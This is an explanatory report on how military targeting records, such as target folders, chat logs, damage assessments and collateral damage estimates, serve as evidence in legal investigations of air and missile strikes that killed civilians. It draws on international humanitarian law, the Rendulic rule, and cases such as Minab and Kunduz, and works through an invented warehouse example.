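# Targeting records and audit trails as evidence in strike investigations

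## What does a strike investigation have to establish?

Armed forces that attack from the air or with missiles create records before, during and after each strike. These records include the target folder (the file that holds the intelligence, imagery, location and justification for one proposed target), approvals, forecasts of civilian harm, saved messages, video and later reports. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what did each step, and with what information, that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision. When a strike kills civilians, investigators use this material to find out why someone chose that building or person as a target. Some forces now also use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends options such as possible targets. These systems create their own records.

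Investigations often take place long after the strike. On 1 April 2018 a US air strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child, and US Africa Command acknowledged both deaths. After civil society organisations sent it more information, the command opened a new assessment, reviewed the strike footage again with new methods and held further interviews. In 2025 it concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes the case. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* recounts a 2015 air strike on a car-bomb factory in Iraq that set off a nearby munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians. Dutch responsibility for the strike became public only in 2019. After such intervals, officers have changed posts and witnesses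 have moved away, and the files from the day may be the only remaining source on what the planners believed.

A strike investigation has to establish what the weapon hit and whether the planners meant to hit it. It also has to establish who approved the attack, what that person knew about the target, and what others in the same force knew. Investigators need to find out what checks anyone made and how recently. They also need to determine how many civilians died and how many civilian deaths the planners had expected.

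Outsiders can often establish what a weapon hit and whom it killed. After a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, the investigative group Bellingcat identified the weapon as a US Tomahawk from video and satellite images, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). But the first explanation of why the school was hit, that planners had relied on outdated targeting data, came from press reports of a preliminary finding by the US military.

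Approval normally comes at the end of a set procedure. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) describes the American version, a six-step cycle set out in a manual. A deliberate strike, on a target developed in advance, goes through the whole cycle. A dynamic strike, on a target that emerges during current operations, goes through a shortened one. A strike that a unit calls in self-defence may skip the cycle, often leaving no intelligence package or estimate of civilian harm to read afterwards.

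### The rules on attack

The law determines which of these facts matter. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that the United States never joined the treaty but does not dispute that the treaty's rule on precautions binds all states as customary law.

Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use,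 and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building can therefore gain or lose this status as its use changes, so the date of a piece of intelligence is as important as its content. If there is doubt about whether a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.

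The proportionality rule limits the harm that an attack on a military objective may do to the civilians around it. Article 51 forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage "anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts. A strike that kills thirty people may have been lawful if the planners had good grounds to expect two deaths. If they expected thirty deaths for little gain, the strike may have been unlawful even if nobody died. An investigator therefore has to establish what harm and advantage the planners expected, because the death toll alone does not show whether the strike was proportionate.

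The precautions in Article 57 are duties about conduct. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and they or others must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. Whether they complied depends on what was feasible, so an investigator needs to know how many minutes the planners had, which sensors were overhead, and whether a newer image was available in an accessible database. Rona argues that a visual inspection at Minab would have shown a playground, bright murals, and a fence between the school and the neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

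Civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach. Nasu (2025), writing about Russia's war in Ukraine, observes that even flagrant violations are hard to prove during a conflict.

### The reasonable commander test

Lawyers apply these rules by asking whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have ordered the attack. The usual starting point for this test is the 1948 judgment in the Hostage case, in which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals for crimes in the Balkans and Norway.

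One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had commanded an army that retreated from Finland into Norway in late 1944. His troops destroyed housing, roads, bridges and ports across the province of Finnmark and removed most of its people. Rendulic pleaded military necessity, saying he had expected Soviet forces to pursue him by land and sea. They did not pursue him to the extent he had feared. The judges conceded that, in hindsight, the evidence could well support the view that there had been no military necessity. But they held that they had to take the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949). Intelligence on Soviet intentions was thin, and cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. They acquitted Rendulic on that part of the charge. Lawyers now call this principle the Rendulic rule, and *The Rendulic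 Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) extends it to air strikes based on intelligence that later proves outdated or false.

The case is the leading authority for judging commanders by what they knew, but it is an awkward foundation for that rule. Nobuo Hayashi, who co-edited a book on the case, explains why in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). Documents from 1944 suggest that Rendulic thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. That idea came largely from Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner for Norway, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October. The prosecution's evidence did not fully reflect the material Norway had gathered, and the tribunal seems to have accepted Rendulic's account of his own fears without properly testing it against documents from the time.

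The rule still applies but is now stricter, and an error must be reasonable as well as honest. According to Hayashi, attackers who make a mistake because they failed to check the accuracy of available information act unreasonably and in bad faith.

The same tribunal's ruling on another defendant, Wilhelm List, the German commander in the south-east, is quoted less often. Reports to List's headquarters described the killing of thousands of people in reprisals. The judges held that a commander who has not read the reports made to him cannot plead ignorance of their contents, and that he has a duty to demand a better report if the one he receives is inadequate. They convicted List partly on the basis of the reports to his headquarters. Together, the two rulings protect a commander who makes a mistake because he had little information, but not one who had good information and did not read it.

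This is why records made at the time become the central evidence. An analyst who fills in a target folder the day before a strike does not know how the strike will turn out, whereas an officer interviewed two years later does, and has a stake in the inquiry's findings. "Available" information also includes more than what the commander happened to read, so an inquiry may need the files of units not involved in the decision, to see what they held and whether it could have reached the commander in time. Files are limited as proof of a state of mind, because a file can show that a message arrived on a screen at 09:14 without showing that anyone read and understood it.

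### Four kinds of inquiry

Several bodies may ask these questions about the same strike, for different purposes and with different powers.

| Inquiry | Purpose | Powers | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualty assessment | Decide whether an operation harmed civilians; draw lessons; support reporting and condolences | Administrative review of military data and outside reports | In US practice, "more likely than not" |
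| Command investigation | Establish facts and causes; look into possible misconduct | An appointed officer takes statements and collects records inside the force | For the US Army, the greater weight of the evidence |
| Independent public inquiry | Give a public account of events and failures | Depends on the mandate; some can compel witnesses, while UN commissions generally cannot | Set by the inquiry; UN commissions often use "reasonable grounds" |
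| Court case | Decide liability or guilt | Can order disclosure, subject to claims of secrecy | Beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials; usually the balance of probabilities in common-law civil claims |

The assessment is the shortest of these and answers the narrowest question. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which governs American practice, bars anyone who took part in the event from assessing it and allows assessors to meet the "more likely than not" standard without examining imagery. A finding that civilians died does not in itself indicate a violation of the law. If credible information points to criminal activity behind the harm, the assessors must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators.

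An assessment can confirm a large loss of life without publicly explaining why the target was chosen. The Department of War accepts that a strike near Saada, Yemen, on 28 April 2025 killed 68 civilians and injured 47. Because the area was contested, the responsible unit did not visit the site or interview witnesses, and relied on intelligence, imagery and open sources. The published entry describes an air strike against "a declared hostile force" but does not identify the intended target or give a reason for choosing it. Staff shortages also limit assessments. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the US civilian-harm programme to a handful, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program*, which reported in August 2026 that a partial revival was possible.

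A commander can order a fuller investigation if an assessment leaves questions open, if there may have been misconduct, or if the matter is complex or significant enough. According to Meier and Hill's *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice*, such an investigation is meant to determine the facts, recommend lessons, and advise whether individual soldiers should be held accountable. The investigating officer can usually see classified files that outsiders will not, but works for the organisation whose conduct is in question.

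An independent investigation answers that objection. Israel's Supreme Court, in its judgment on targeted killings, allowed lethal force only if a thorough and independent investigation followed each attack. The investigators were to examine how precisely the attackers had identified the target. Waldman and Paradis find this persuasive because people follow rules more carefully when they are certain that someone will check, and they propose automatic audits of strikes that bypass the normal targeting process. But an independent body without access to the files may know less than the commander's own investigator.

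Courts have the strongest formal powers, and must also decide which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the case. The Nuremberg judges had an unusually large supply of documents. Most of the prosecution's documents in *The Hostages Trial* were orders, reports and war diaries that Allied armies had captured when Germany collapsed. A court hearing a case about a modern air strike usually has to ask the state that carried it out for the records.

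### Mistake, breach and crime

People arguing publicly about a strike tend to confuse mistakes, breaches and crimes. A mistake is a factual finding that the attackers believed something false, for instance that a school was a barracks. A breach is a finding that a state failed to meet a legal duty. A crime is a finding about an individual, and it normally requires proof of that person's state of mind as well as of what happened.

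Calling a strike a mistake doesn't settle whether anyone committed a crime or whether the state broke its legal obligations. According to a draft of *Mistakes in War* (2024), after US forces bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined sixteen service members but concluded that no war crime had occurred. The published article, Hathaway and Khan's *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), argues that some such mistakes are criminally culpable and that states have a duty to prevent some of them.

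Minab shows how an attack can breach one rule without breaching the others. Based on the findings reported in March 2026, Rona doubts that the attack broke the rule of distinction, provided that the planners honestly mistook the school for part of the military compound. Proportionality hardly arises, because planners who see no civilians have no civilian harm to weigh. Rona does find an almost certain breach of the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise concluded that the findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

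Whether anyone committed a crime is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, does not make failing to take precautions a crime. Rona, who helped draft the court's Elements of Crimes, recalls that the drafters left it out because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. Rona bases the case for a war crime under US law on a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule does not list schools, so this argument depends on treating a school as a building dedicated to religion, art, science or charity.

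Marta Bo of the Asser Institute accepts that a failure of precautions is not itself a crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime of attacking civilians requires. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that the planners would struggle to deny having at least accepted the risk. Rona instead assumes good faith, and the reported findings about old data are not enough to show which of them is right. A saved message from an analyst warning that the building was now a school, followed by an approval, would strongly support Bo's view. A folder in which nobody had raised a doubt would fit Rona's assumption better, though there would still have been a breach of precautions.

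The two legal findings also require different amounts of detail. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole and can owe compensation for a breach even if no court convicts an officer. Evidence that the force had the correct information, or could feasibly have obtained it, and did not use it may be enough to show the breach. A prosecutor must also establish which person saw which warning and when, and that person may be far from the launch. Rona expects those who set the policies behind a strike to be more exposed to prosecution than a subordinate who carried out an order without knowing it was unlawful.

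## What records does a strike leave behind?

A prosecutor who wants to know which officer first saw a warning must know where it would be recorded. For American strikes, published doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed services, explains much of this. Their *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the six-phase targeting cycle, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) prescribes the entries in a target folder and includes sample folders for imaginary targets. Both documents are several years old, so the forms in use today may differ. Commanders may also depart from the cycle in exceptional circumstances, so a missing record does not by itself prove a breach of the law.

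The table lists the records in roughly the order a force makes them. A targeteer is a specialist who develops targets for a command.

| Record | Who makes it, and when | Purpose | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry and identification number | Intelligence analysts, often years earlier | Give each place one identity across the force | Which building the analysts meant and what they thought it was for | That its use had not changed |
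| Target folder | Targeteers, from nomination onwards | Describe and justify the target | The recorded reasons and sources | That the commander read them |
| Vetting entry | Intelligence agencies, before validation | Check a doubtful identification | Which agencies agreed, commented or abstained | That an abstaining agency had no doubts |
| Validation entry | A command's targeting board | Confirm that the target is lawful and useful | Who accepted the target, where and when | What evidence that person considered |
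| Target lists and no-strike list | Command staff, throughout the operation | Sort targets; mark protected places | A place's status on a given date | That an unlisted place had no protection |
| Weapon choice | Weapons planners, usually after validation | Match the weapon to the intended damage | Which options the planners compared | Where the weapon landed |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained analysts, before the attack | Forecast civilian harm | The harm the force expected | The harm that occurred |
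| Legal review | Military lawyers, during planning and at the decision | Advise on the law and the rules of engagement | What the lawyer knew and advised | That the commander followed the advice |
| Approval | A commander or higher official | Authorise the attack | Who authorised it, and on what conditions | How carefully that person considered it |
| Tasking order | Staff, after approval | Assign aircraft, weapons and times | What the unit had orders to hit | What else the crew knew |
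| Chat log and radio recording | Crews, analysts and headquarters, during the operation | Coordinate | What someone sent or said, and when | That the recipient took it in |
| Watch log | Duty officers, during their shift | Keep a running note of events | When headquarters noted an event | What the duty officer left out |
| Cockpit, weapon or drone video | Cameras that crews control | Aim and observe | What was in the frame | What was outside it or under a roof |
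| Mission report | The aircrew or unit, after the strike | Report the result | What the crew claimed to have done and seen | That the account is complete |
| Battle damage assessment | Analysts, hours or days later | Decide whether to attack again | Visible damage and its military effect | How many people died inside |
| After-action report | The responsible unit or commander, later still | Explain the operation and draw lessons | The unit's settled account | What its authors believed beforehand |

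### A deliberate strike

A deliberate strike usually begins with an entry in a national intelligence database. The database covers installations, which are groups of related facilities, usually side by side. A commander validates a facility, not the whole installation, as a target. Each facility's identification number combines the installation's number with a five-character suffix for the facility. The first two characters of the suffix identify the production centre that created the entry, so an investigator can trace the entry to its producer. If analysts draw the outline too widely, a military entry may include a civilian building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff anticipate overlapping outlines and duplicate entries, and ask analysts who find them to have the responsible producer merge or correct them.

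Once someone nominates a facility, targeteers open an electronic folder. In it they describe the place, explain its function and its value to the adversary, and list their intelligence reports by serial number, originator and date. Drone video and tactical reports often have no serial number, and targeteers must put these in the folder too, so that all the intelligence they used stays on record. An investigator can then check the stated reasons against the sources. But the rule covers only the intelligence targeteers used, so a report they read and discarded may leave no trace.

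Each text entry in a folder begins with a "date of last information", which the instruction defines as the date on which someone created or revised the entry. An analyst who rewrites a description today from a three-year-old photograph gives it today's date, so an investigator has to go to the original image or report to learn how old the information was. In the sample folder for a communications relay centre, most of the text dates from April 2012, but one agency's comment refers to a July 2008 graphic that still labels a recreation area "Unidentified Area". Analysts need to recheck target graphics only every five years in routine planning, but in a crisis they must recheck the relevant ones as quickly as possible before operations begin.

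Some entries can appear without anyone having made a judgment. If an analyst doesn't select a confidence level, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". Before vetting, the entry on collateral damage considerations must contain at least the words "none identified at this time", which may follow a thorough search or no search at all. Targeteers can also fill in an optional entry for intelligence gaps. When they do, it is unusually good evidence because it lists the information they knew they lacked.

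The expectation statement is the record that comes closest to the "anticipated" advantage in the proportionality rule. In it, targeteers forecast the effect on the adversary, the time needed for recovery and the military or political advantage to their own side. The sample statement forecasts a 15 per cent loss of early-warning capability and a recovery time of three to six weeks, but gives the military or political advantages as "currently unknown". In a real case, the forecast would be useful evidence of what the commander hoped to gain. If the advantages were listed as unknown, an investigator would have reason to ask what the commander had weighed against the expected civilian harm.

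A commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet a target that analysts may have misidentified or that may also have a civilian use, but vetting is optional. The agencies' votes do not restrict the commander's authority to attack, and their comments can reveal more than their votes. In the sample folder, one agency abstains and another concurs but notes that the entry on collateral damage considerations is missing.

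At target validation, a board or a designated officer checks that the proposed target is a lawful military objective and serves the commander's aims. The validation entry gives the target's number, the forum, the date, the command, the officer and the list on which the target was placed. The entry need not include legal advice, though military lawyers advise throughout the process, so an investigator may have to look for the lawyer's opinion in minutes, e-mails or notes. The sample entry is dated 26 February 2012 but describes a validation on 12 July 2012, presumably by mistake. If a real folder contained such a discrepancy, an investigator would need to find out whether someone had mistyped a date or rewritten the entry later.

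Validated targets go on the joint target list or, if conditions apply to attacking them, on the restricted target list. A separate no-strike list names protected places, such as hospitals and schools. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), an instruction on no-strike procedures, covers how entries are nominated, verified, approved and distributed, and how their status changes. A complete history would therefore show when a place was added to or removed from the list. A place's absence from the records is much weaker evidence of its status, because under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's target development instruction, analysts do not create database records for some protected places, such as residential areas. When vetting reveals a protected facility that merits a record, analysts have up to 30 days to nominate it.

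Planners normally choose weapons and aimpoints and complete the collateral damage estimate after validation. An officer who validated a target in May may never have seen the estimate finished in June. The sample estimate specifies the weapon and approach heading, and gives casualty figures of 13 by day and 20 by night. Targeting teams usually prepare several weapon options per target, which can show whether the planners considered a less harmful way to attack.

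### The approval chain

Air, land and maritime commanders nominate targets for a set period, and staff merge the nominations into a draft list ranked by priority. The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, approves, rejects or amends this list. If concerns about collateral damage exceed the regional command's criteria for sensitive targets, the defense secretary or the president decides. After approval, staff issue tasking orders and the units plan their missions.

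The joint force commander may see little of the target folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a process in which targeteers condense each folder into a brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. The draft list can also contain more targets than the force can attack in the period. An investigator therefore cannot infer from the list's approval that the commander considered a particular building, or even expected an attack on it during that period. The investigator needs the briefing slides and minutes as well as the folder to establish what the commander knew.

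During the mission, staff are supposed to check that planned targets still serve the commander's objectives and that their locations are accurate. Evidence of this last check is more likely to be in a chat log than in the folder.

A strike by an alliance can leave records in several countries. NATO has its own six-phase targeting cycle. American commanders in a multinational force follow allied procedures that the United States has ratified, and follow others where they are applicable and consistent with US law. An investigator has to work out which rules, and which edition of them, governed each step. When NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016) came into force, NATO ordered holders to destroy the previous edition. The 2021 edition has since replaced the 2016 one. American producers also mark target material for release to particular allies, so a partner's copy of a target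 folder may lack some of the sources in the original.

### Video, mission reports and damage assessment

After an air strike, the crew or unit files a mission report. Cruise missiles have no crew, and American doctrine lists a separate "Indigo" report for them. Investigators can check both reports against video, but a crew chooses where to point a camera, and the picture from a weapon's own camera ends at impact.

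Battle damage assessment, the staged review of what the weapon hit and with what effect, has three phases.

- Phase I estimates the physical damage. Analysts usually work from a single source, such as cockpit video, and report a hit or a miss within one to two hours of receiving the information.
- Phase II combines all available sources and asks whether the target can still do its job. The report is due four to six hours after the information arrives.
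- Phase III assesses the effect on the wider system to which the target belonged, such as an air-defence network. Analysts report daily.

Analysts grade their findings on physical damage as confirmed, probable or possible. They must also report collateral damage, but the main purpose of the process is to help a commander decide whether to attack again. A phase I report can accurately record a direct hit and contain no information about who was in the building.

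Two practices reduce the value of these assessments as independent evidence. When no observation is available, analysts may enter the damage predicted before the strike as a placeholder, so an investigator has to check whether a figure was observed or predicted. Under the doctrine, the targeteer who developed the target should also preferably carry out the assessment or contribute to it. That person knows the building best but is reviewing the results of their own work.

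### A dynamic strike

In a dynamic strike, a force may have only minutes for the same decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators detect a possible target, identify and locate it, and keep it in view. At the "target" step, staff validate the target, check it against the law and the restricted and no-strike lists, and estimate the collateral damage. They should apply the same general standards of diligence as in a deliberate strike, but may have much less detail. A single aircraft with cameras and weapons can carry out every step from finding the target to the first assessment, with much less coordination.

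Much of the evidence about a strike is in the chat log, the radio traffic, the video and the watch log. A drone analyst types what the camera shows, a controller asks for clearance by radio, and a duty officer notes the time of the approval. A lawyer may answer in the chat or aloud across the room, and spoken advice survives only if someone recorded it or wrote it down. Chat messages have exact times and keep the sender's own words, including doubts that an author might have edited out of a finished target folder. But they are short and full of abbreviations, and people working on the same strike may be in different channels.

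Some of these records may never have existed. Waldman and Paradis note that military lawyers sometimes cannot take part in individual dynamic targeting decisions and instead advise on the commander's general approval system, in which case there is no legal opinion on the particular target to find. They also cite an independent assessment, required by Congress, of how the Defense Department handles civilian harm. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, carried it out and found that, in the campaign against the Islamic State, the cell tracking civilian casualties received significantly less video of self-defence strikes than of preplanned ones. When partner forces had asked for the strike, the cell had to rely on unreliable assessments by the Iraqi military. One Air Force officer told the *New York Times* that self-defence strikes made up about 80 per cent of American sorties by late 2018.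 If that is right, most strikes by then were of the kind for which the cell received less video.

### Before and after

A record made before a strike is usually better evidence of what its author believed than one made afterward, but it isn't neutral. A targeteer who has spent weeks on a folder may want the board to accept the target, and an officer who expects a later review may word the record with that review in mind.

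People who write records after a strike that killed civilians may face discipline or be protecting colleagues. They may also sincerely remember their earlier doubts as weaker than they were. An investigator should therefore give more weight to a statement that harms its writer, such as a pilot's report of seeing children, than to one that clears the writer of blame. But only records made after the strike can show what the weapon did. A mission report is good evidence of actual deaths but very weak evidence of the harm expected beforehand, which the target folder documents well.

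A record's date does not always show which kind it is. Someone can revise a database entry after a strike, so an investigator needs the version history to see what it contained on the day. The 2016 instruction leaves backup procedures to each producer, so an older version may not survive. Video footage dates from the time of the strike, but an officer's written description of it a month later is an after-the-event account, with all the weaknesses of such accounts.

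### One warehouse

The following records are invented. They concern a deliberate strike on a warehouse, and all times are local.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Satellite image | Crates beside the warehouse, which analysts identify as rocket crates |
| 12 May | Target folder | Weapons store with no civilian use; the only source is the image of 3 March |
| 28 May | Validation entry | A named colonel places the warehouse on the joint target list |
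| 4 June | Collateral damage estimate | No civilian casualties expected at night |
| 9 June, 16:00 | Approval | A general approves a list of 40 targets, including the warehouse |
| 9 June, 18:30 | Tasking order | One aircraft to attack at 02:30 |
| 10 June, 01:52 | Chat log | A drone analyst reports about 15 people asleep in the yard, some apparently children, and sacks of flour by the door |
| 10 June, 02:07 | Chat log | The targeting desk replies that the folder is valid and lists no civilian concerns |
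| 10 June, 02:30 | Weapon video | The bomb hits the roof |
| 10 June, 03:45 | Mission report | The crew reports a direct hit and does not mention people |
| 10 June, 04:20 | Phase I damage assessment | Building destroyed; no secondary explosions visible |

The folder describes a weapons store with no civilian use, but the first chat message describes families sleeping beside food. An investigator should first check whether the clocks were accurate. If the chat server was running an hour slow, the analyst actually sent the warning at 02:52, after the bomb had fallen. The investigator can settle this from the drone video if it shows both the sleeping people and the explosion. The video can also show whether the analyst was right about the children.

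If the times are correct, the force had a report of civilians 38 minutes before impact. The reply at 02:07 is especially valuable because it shows that someone at the targeting desk had received the warning, or at least a question prompted by it. That person answered a new observation by citing a folder whose only source was 99 days old. There is no sign that anyone made a new collateral damage estimate, although the old one assumed an empty site. The records also contain no reason why the attack could not wait. This is substantial evidence that the force failed in its duty to verify the target and to suspend the attack if necessary.

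The records do not show that the folder was wrong in March. Someone may have moved the rockets out since then, and the absence of secondary explosions is weak evidence for this. If the rockets were still inside, the warehouse could have been a lawful target, but someone still had to weigh its destruction against the lives of about 15 people.

The records also do not show what the general and the aircrew knew. The general approved the list almost ten hours before the warning, and nothing indicates that anyone relayed the warning to the general. The crew may have honestly left civilians out of the mission report if they were not in the chat channel. The investigator would next need the channel's membership list, the radio recordings from 01:52 to 02:30 and the watch log. If a controller relayed the warning to the cockpit, the omission becomes much harder to explain.

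## What does a collateral damage estimate prove?

In the hypothetical warehouse case, the collateral damage estimate for a night strike was zero civilian casualties, but a drone analyst later reported about 15 people asleep in the yard. To judge whether the planners should have expected people there, an investigator needs to know how analysts calculate such estimates.

American analysts estimate collateral damage with a method set out in the instruction that also governs no-strike lists. Two older editions are public: the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and the 2015 edition. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, and students still learn the same five levels. Other details may have changed since 2015, so an investigator needs the edition in force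 on the day of the strike.

### The five levels

Analysts first work out the area in which a weapon could harm civilians. They look up a distance, the collateral effects radius, and measure it outwards from the aimpoint or the edge of the target. The radius combines the reach of the warhead's fragments or blast with the likely error in locating and hitting the target. If no civilians or protected objects are inside that area, the estimate is "low" and the analysts can usually stop. Otherwise it is "high" and they go to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the attack may allow a smaller radius.

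| Level | What analysts use | Main restriction if the result is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | One radius for nearly every conventional US weapon | None |
| 2. General analysis | The largest radius for guided weapons | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | The radius of a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4. Refined analysis | The radius within which blast could damage nearby buildings | For most bombs, a delayed fuze, so that they explode underground or inside the target |
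| 5. Casualty analysis | A forecast number of civilian casualties | The weapon already chosen and, if necessary, a set time of day |

A low result can still leave some risk to civilians. At the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the hazard radius so that an unprotected person in the open beyond it has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors and that the ground or the target building will absorb the fragments, so they assess damage to buildings instead. If an outdoor site such as a park or a tent lies inside the level 3 hazard area, they must estimate casualties at level 5. Targets with both military and civilian uses also require a level 5 analysis.

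Analysts and weapons planners can reduce the expected harm by choosing a smaller warhead, delaying the fuze or moving the aimpoint. They can also recommend a direction of approach, since most fragments fly forwards, and take account of a wall or building that shields civilians. Some of these measures help one group at the expense of another: a bomb that bursts in the air does less blast damage to buildings, but its fragments are more dangerous to people outside.

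Gregory McNeal gives an example in *Guest Post*, an article for the website Lawfare that summarizes research on US targeting. Planners might predict that a 1,000-pound bomb will kill everyone in two rooms of a building and nobody in a third. A 500-pound bomb, or an explosion in the far corner of the first room, might spare the people in the second.

### A worked estimate

At level 5, analysts calculate the casualties for each affected building or outdoor site:

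**casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

A building's affected area is its length times its width times the number of floors, multiplied by the share of the building inside the radius. The number of people comes from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events, and for building uses such as schools, hospitals and apartment blocks. Analysts can replace the table's figure if they have better intelligence.

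The casualty factor is either 1.0, for outdoor sites and any building that reaches into the inner half of the radius, or 0.25, for a building that lies only in the outer half. Analysts add up the results, include any known involuntary human shields, and round up to a whole number.

The following numbers are invented. A bomb has a radius of 100 feet, and a block of flats stands 45 feet from the aimpoint. Its two floors, each 50 by 40 feet, total 4,000 square feet (about 370 square metres), all inside the radius. The table lists five people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. The estimate is therefore 4 × 5 × 1.0 = 20 casualties at night and 4 × 1 × 1.0 = 4 by day.

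Under the 2009 and 2015 editions, analysts compare these figures with a cut-off value that political leaders or senior commanders have set for the operation. If at least one figure is at or below the cut-off, the result is low, but with a restriction such as "day attack only". If every figure is above it, the result is "5 High", and the defense secretary or the president must approve the strike unless they have delegated that power. With a cut-off of 10, small changes in the example have large effects:

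| Change to the example | Night | Day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 | Low, for a day attack only |
| Planners move the aimpoint 10 feet further away | 5 | 1 | Low, by day or night |
| Analysts assume three people per 1,000 square feet by day, not one | 20 | 12 | High; the defense secretary or the president decides |

Moving the aimpoint ten feet puts the whole building in the outer half of the radius, so the casualty factor falls to 0.25. This cuts the forecast by three-quarters, although the real danger would decline more gradually. Changing the daytime density by only two people per 1,000 square feet takes the decision away from the commander in the field.

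Policy sets the cut-off, which has varied widely between wars. McNeal reports that in Iraq in about 2005, a pre-planned strike needed approval from the defense secretary or above if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan in about 2010, one expected civilian casualty was enough to require that approval. Commanders in Iraq could therefore have approved the strike in the example themselves, by day or night, but commanders in Afghanistan would have needed approval from Washington.

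The trade publication Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the publication that without a cut-off or something similar, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable.

### What the method leaves out

The most serious omission from a collateral damage estimate is a check on whether the target was identified correctly. Analysts confirm that someone has identified the target, but they are not responsible for identifying it themselves. The 2015 edition notes in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. If analysts know that a target also has a civilian use, they count everyone in the affected part as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence. If they think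 it is purely military, they do not count the people inside. A planner who mistakes a full school for a barracks can therefore do every calculation correctly and still get an estimate of zero civilian casualties.

The method also excludes people whose presence analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars, though analysts are expected to look for predictable gatherings, such as a football match or rush-hour traffic. The regional tables describe normal life, so they may be badly wrong in a city under siege, where several families may be sheltering in one house.

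The 2015 edition excludes secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel, because analysts cannot consistently predict them. It tells commanders to consider the risk but gives them no way to quantify it. The 2009 edition's list of exclusions does not mention them. Such explosions can cause most of the deaths in a strike, as in the 2015 strike on the car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq.

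A collateral damage estimate includes only some longer-term harm. At level 1, analysts must check whether a strike could cause flooding, uncontrollable fire or a release of toxic or radioactive material. If they cannot avoid such a hazard, specialist agencies assess it and add any casualties they forecast to the total. Civilian power lines also count as protected objects, but the casualty formula does not include later deaths caused by a loss of electricity, such as that of a hospital patient a week after the strike.

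Analysts also assume that the weapon will work as designed. They do not have to make an estimate for many direct-fire weapons, including aircraft cannon and small rockets.

### What an investigator can learn from an estimate

A full level 5 worksheet is useful evidence because someone else can check it. It lists each building on its own line, with its use, size, assumed population and casualty factor. An investigator can compare the worksheet with a satellite image to see whether the analysts left out a house or a floor. The radius is harder for outsiders to check because the military keeps the tables on a classified network. Many analysts use a software tool called DCiDE. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that such tools need direct input from trained analysts, so an investigator should ask for the inputs as well as the result.

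The worksheet shows what harm the analysts foresaw, and the restrictions show which precautions they thought necessary. If an estimate allowed only a day attack with a delayed fuze and the weapon video shows a night attack, the force did not follow its own precautions. The investigator would then need to find out whether anyone made a new estimate or approved the change. Analysts who replace a table figure with their own observations must note this on the estimate, so an unusually low population figure without a note needs an explanation. A run of estimates just below the cut-off would also be reason to check the inputs.

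A dynamic strike may have no worksheet. An aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a quick "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method and say someone should document it for later review.

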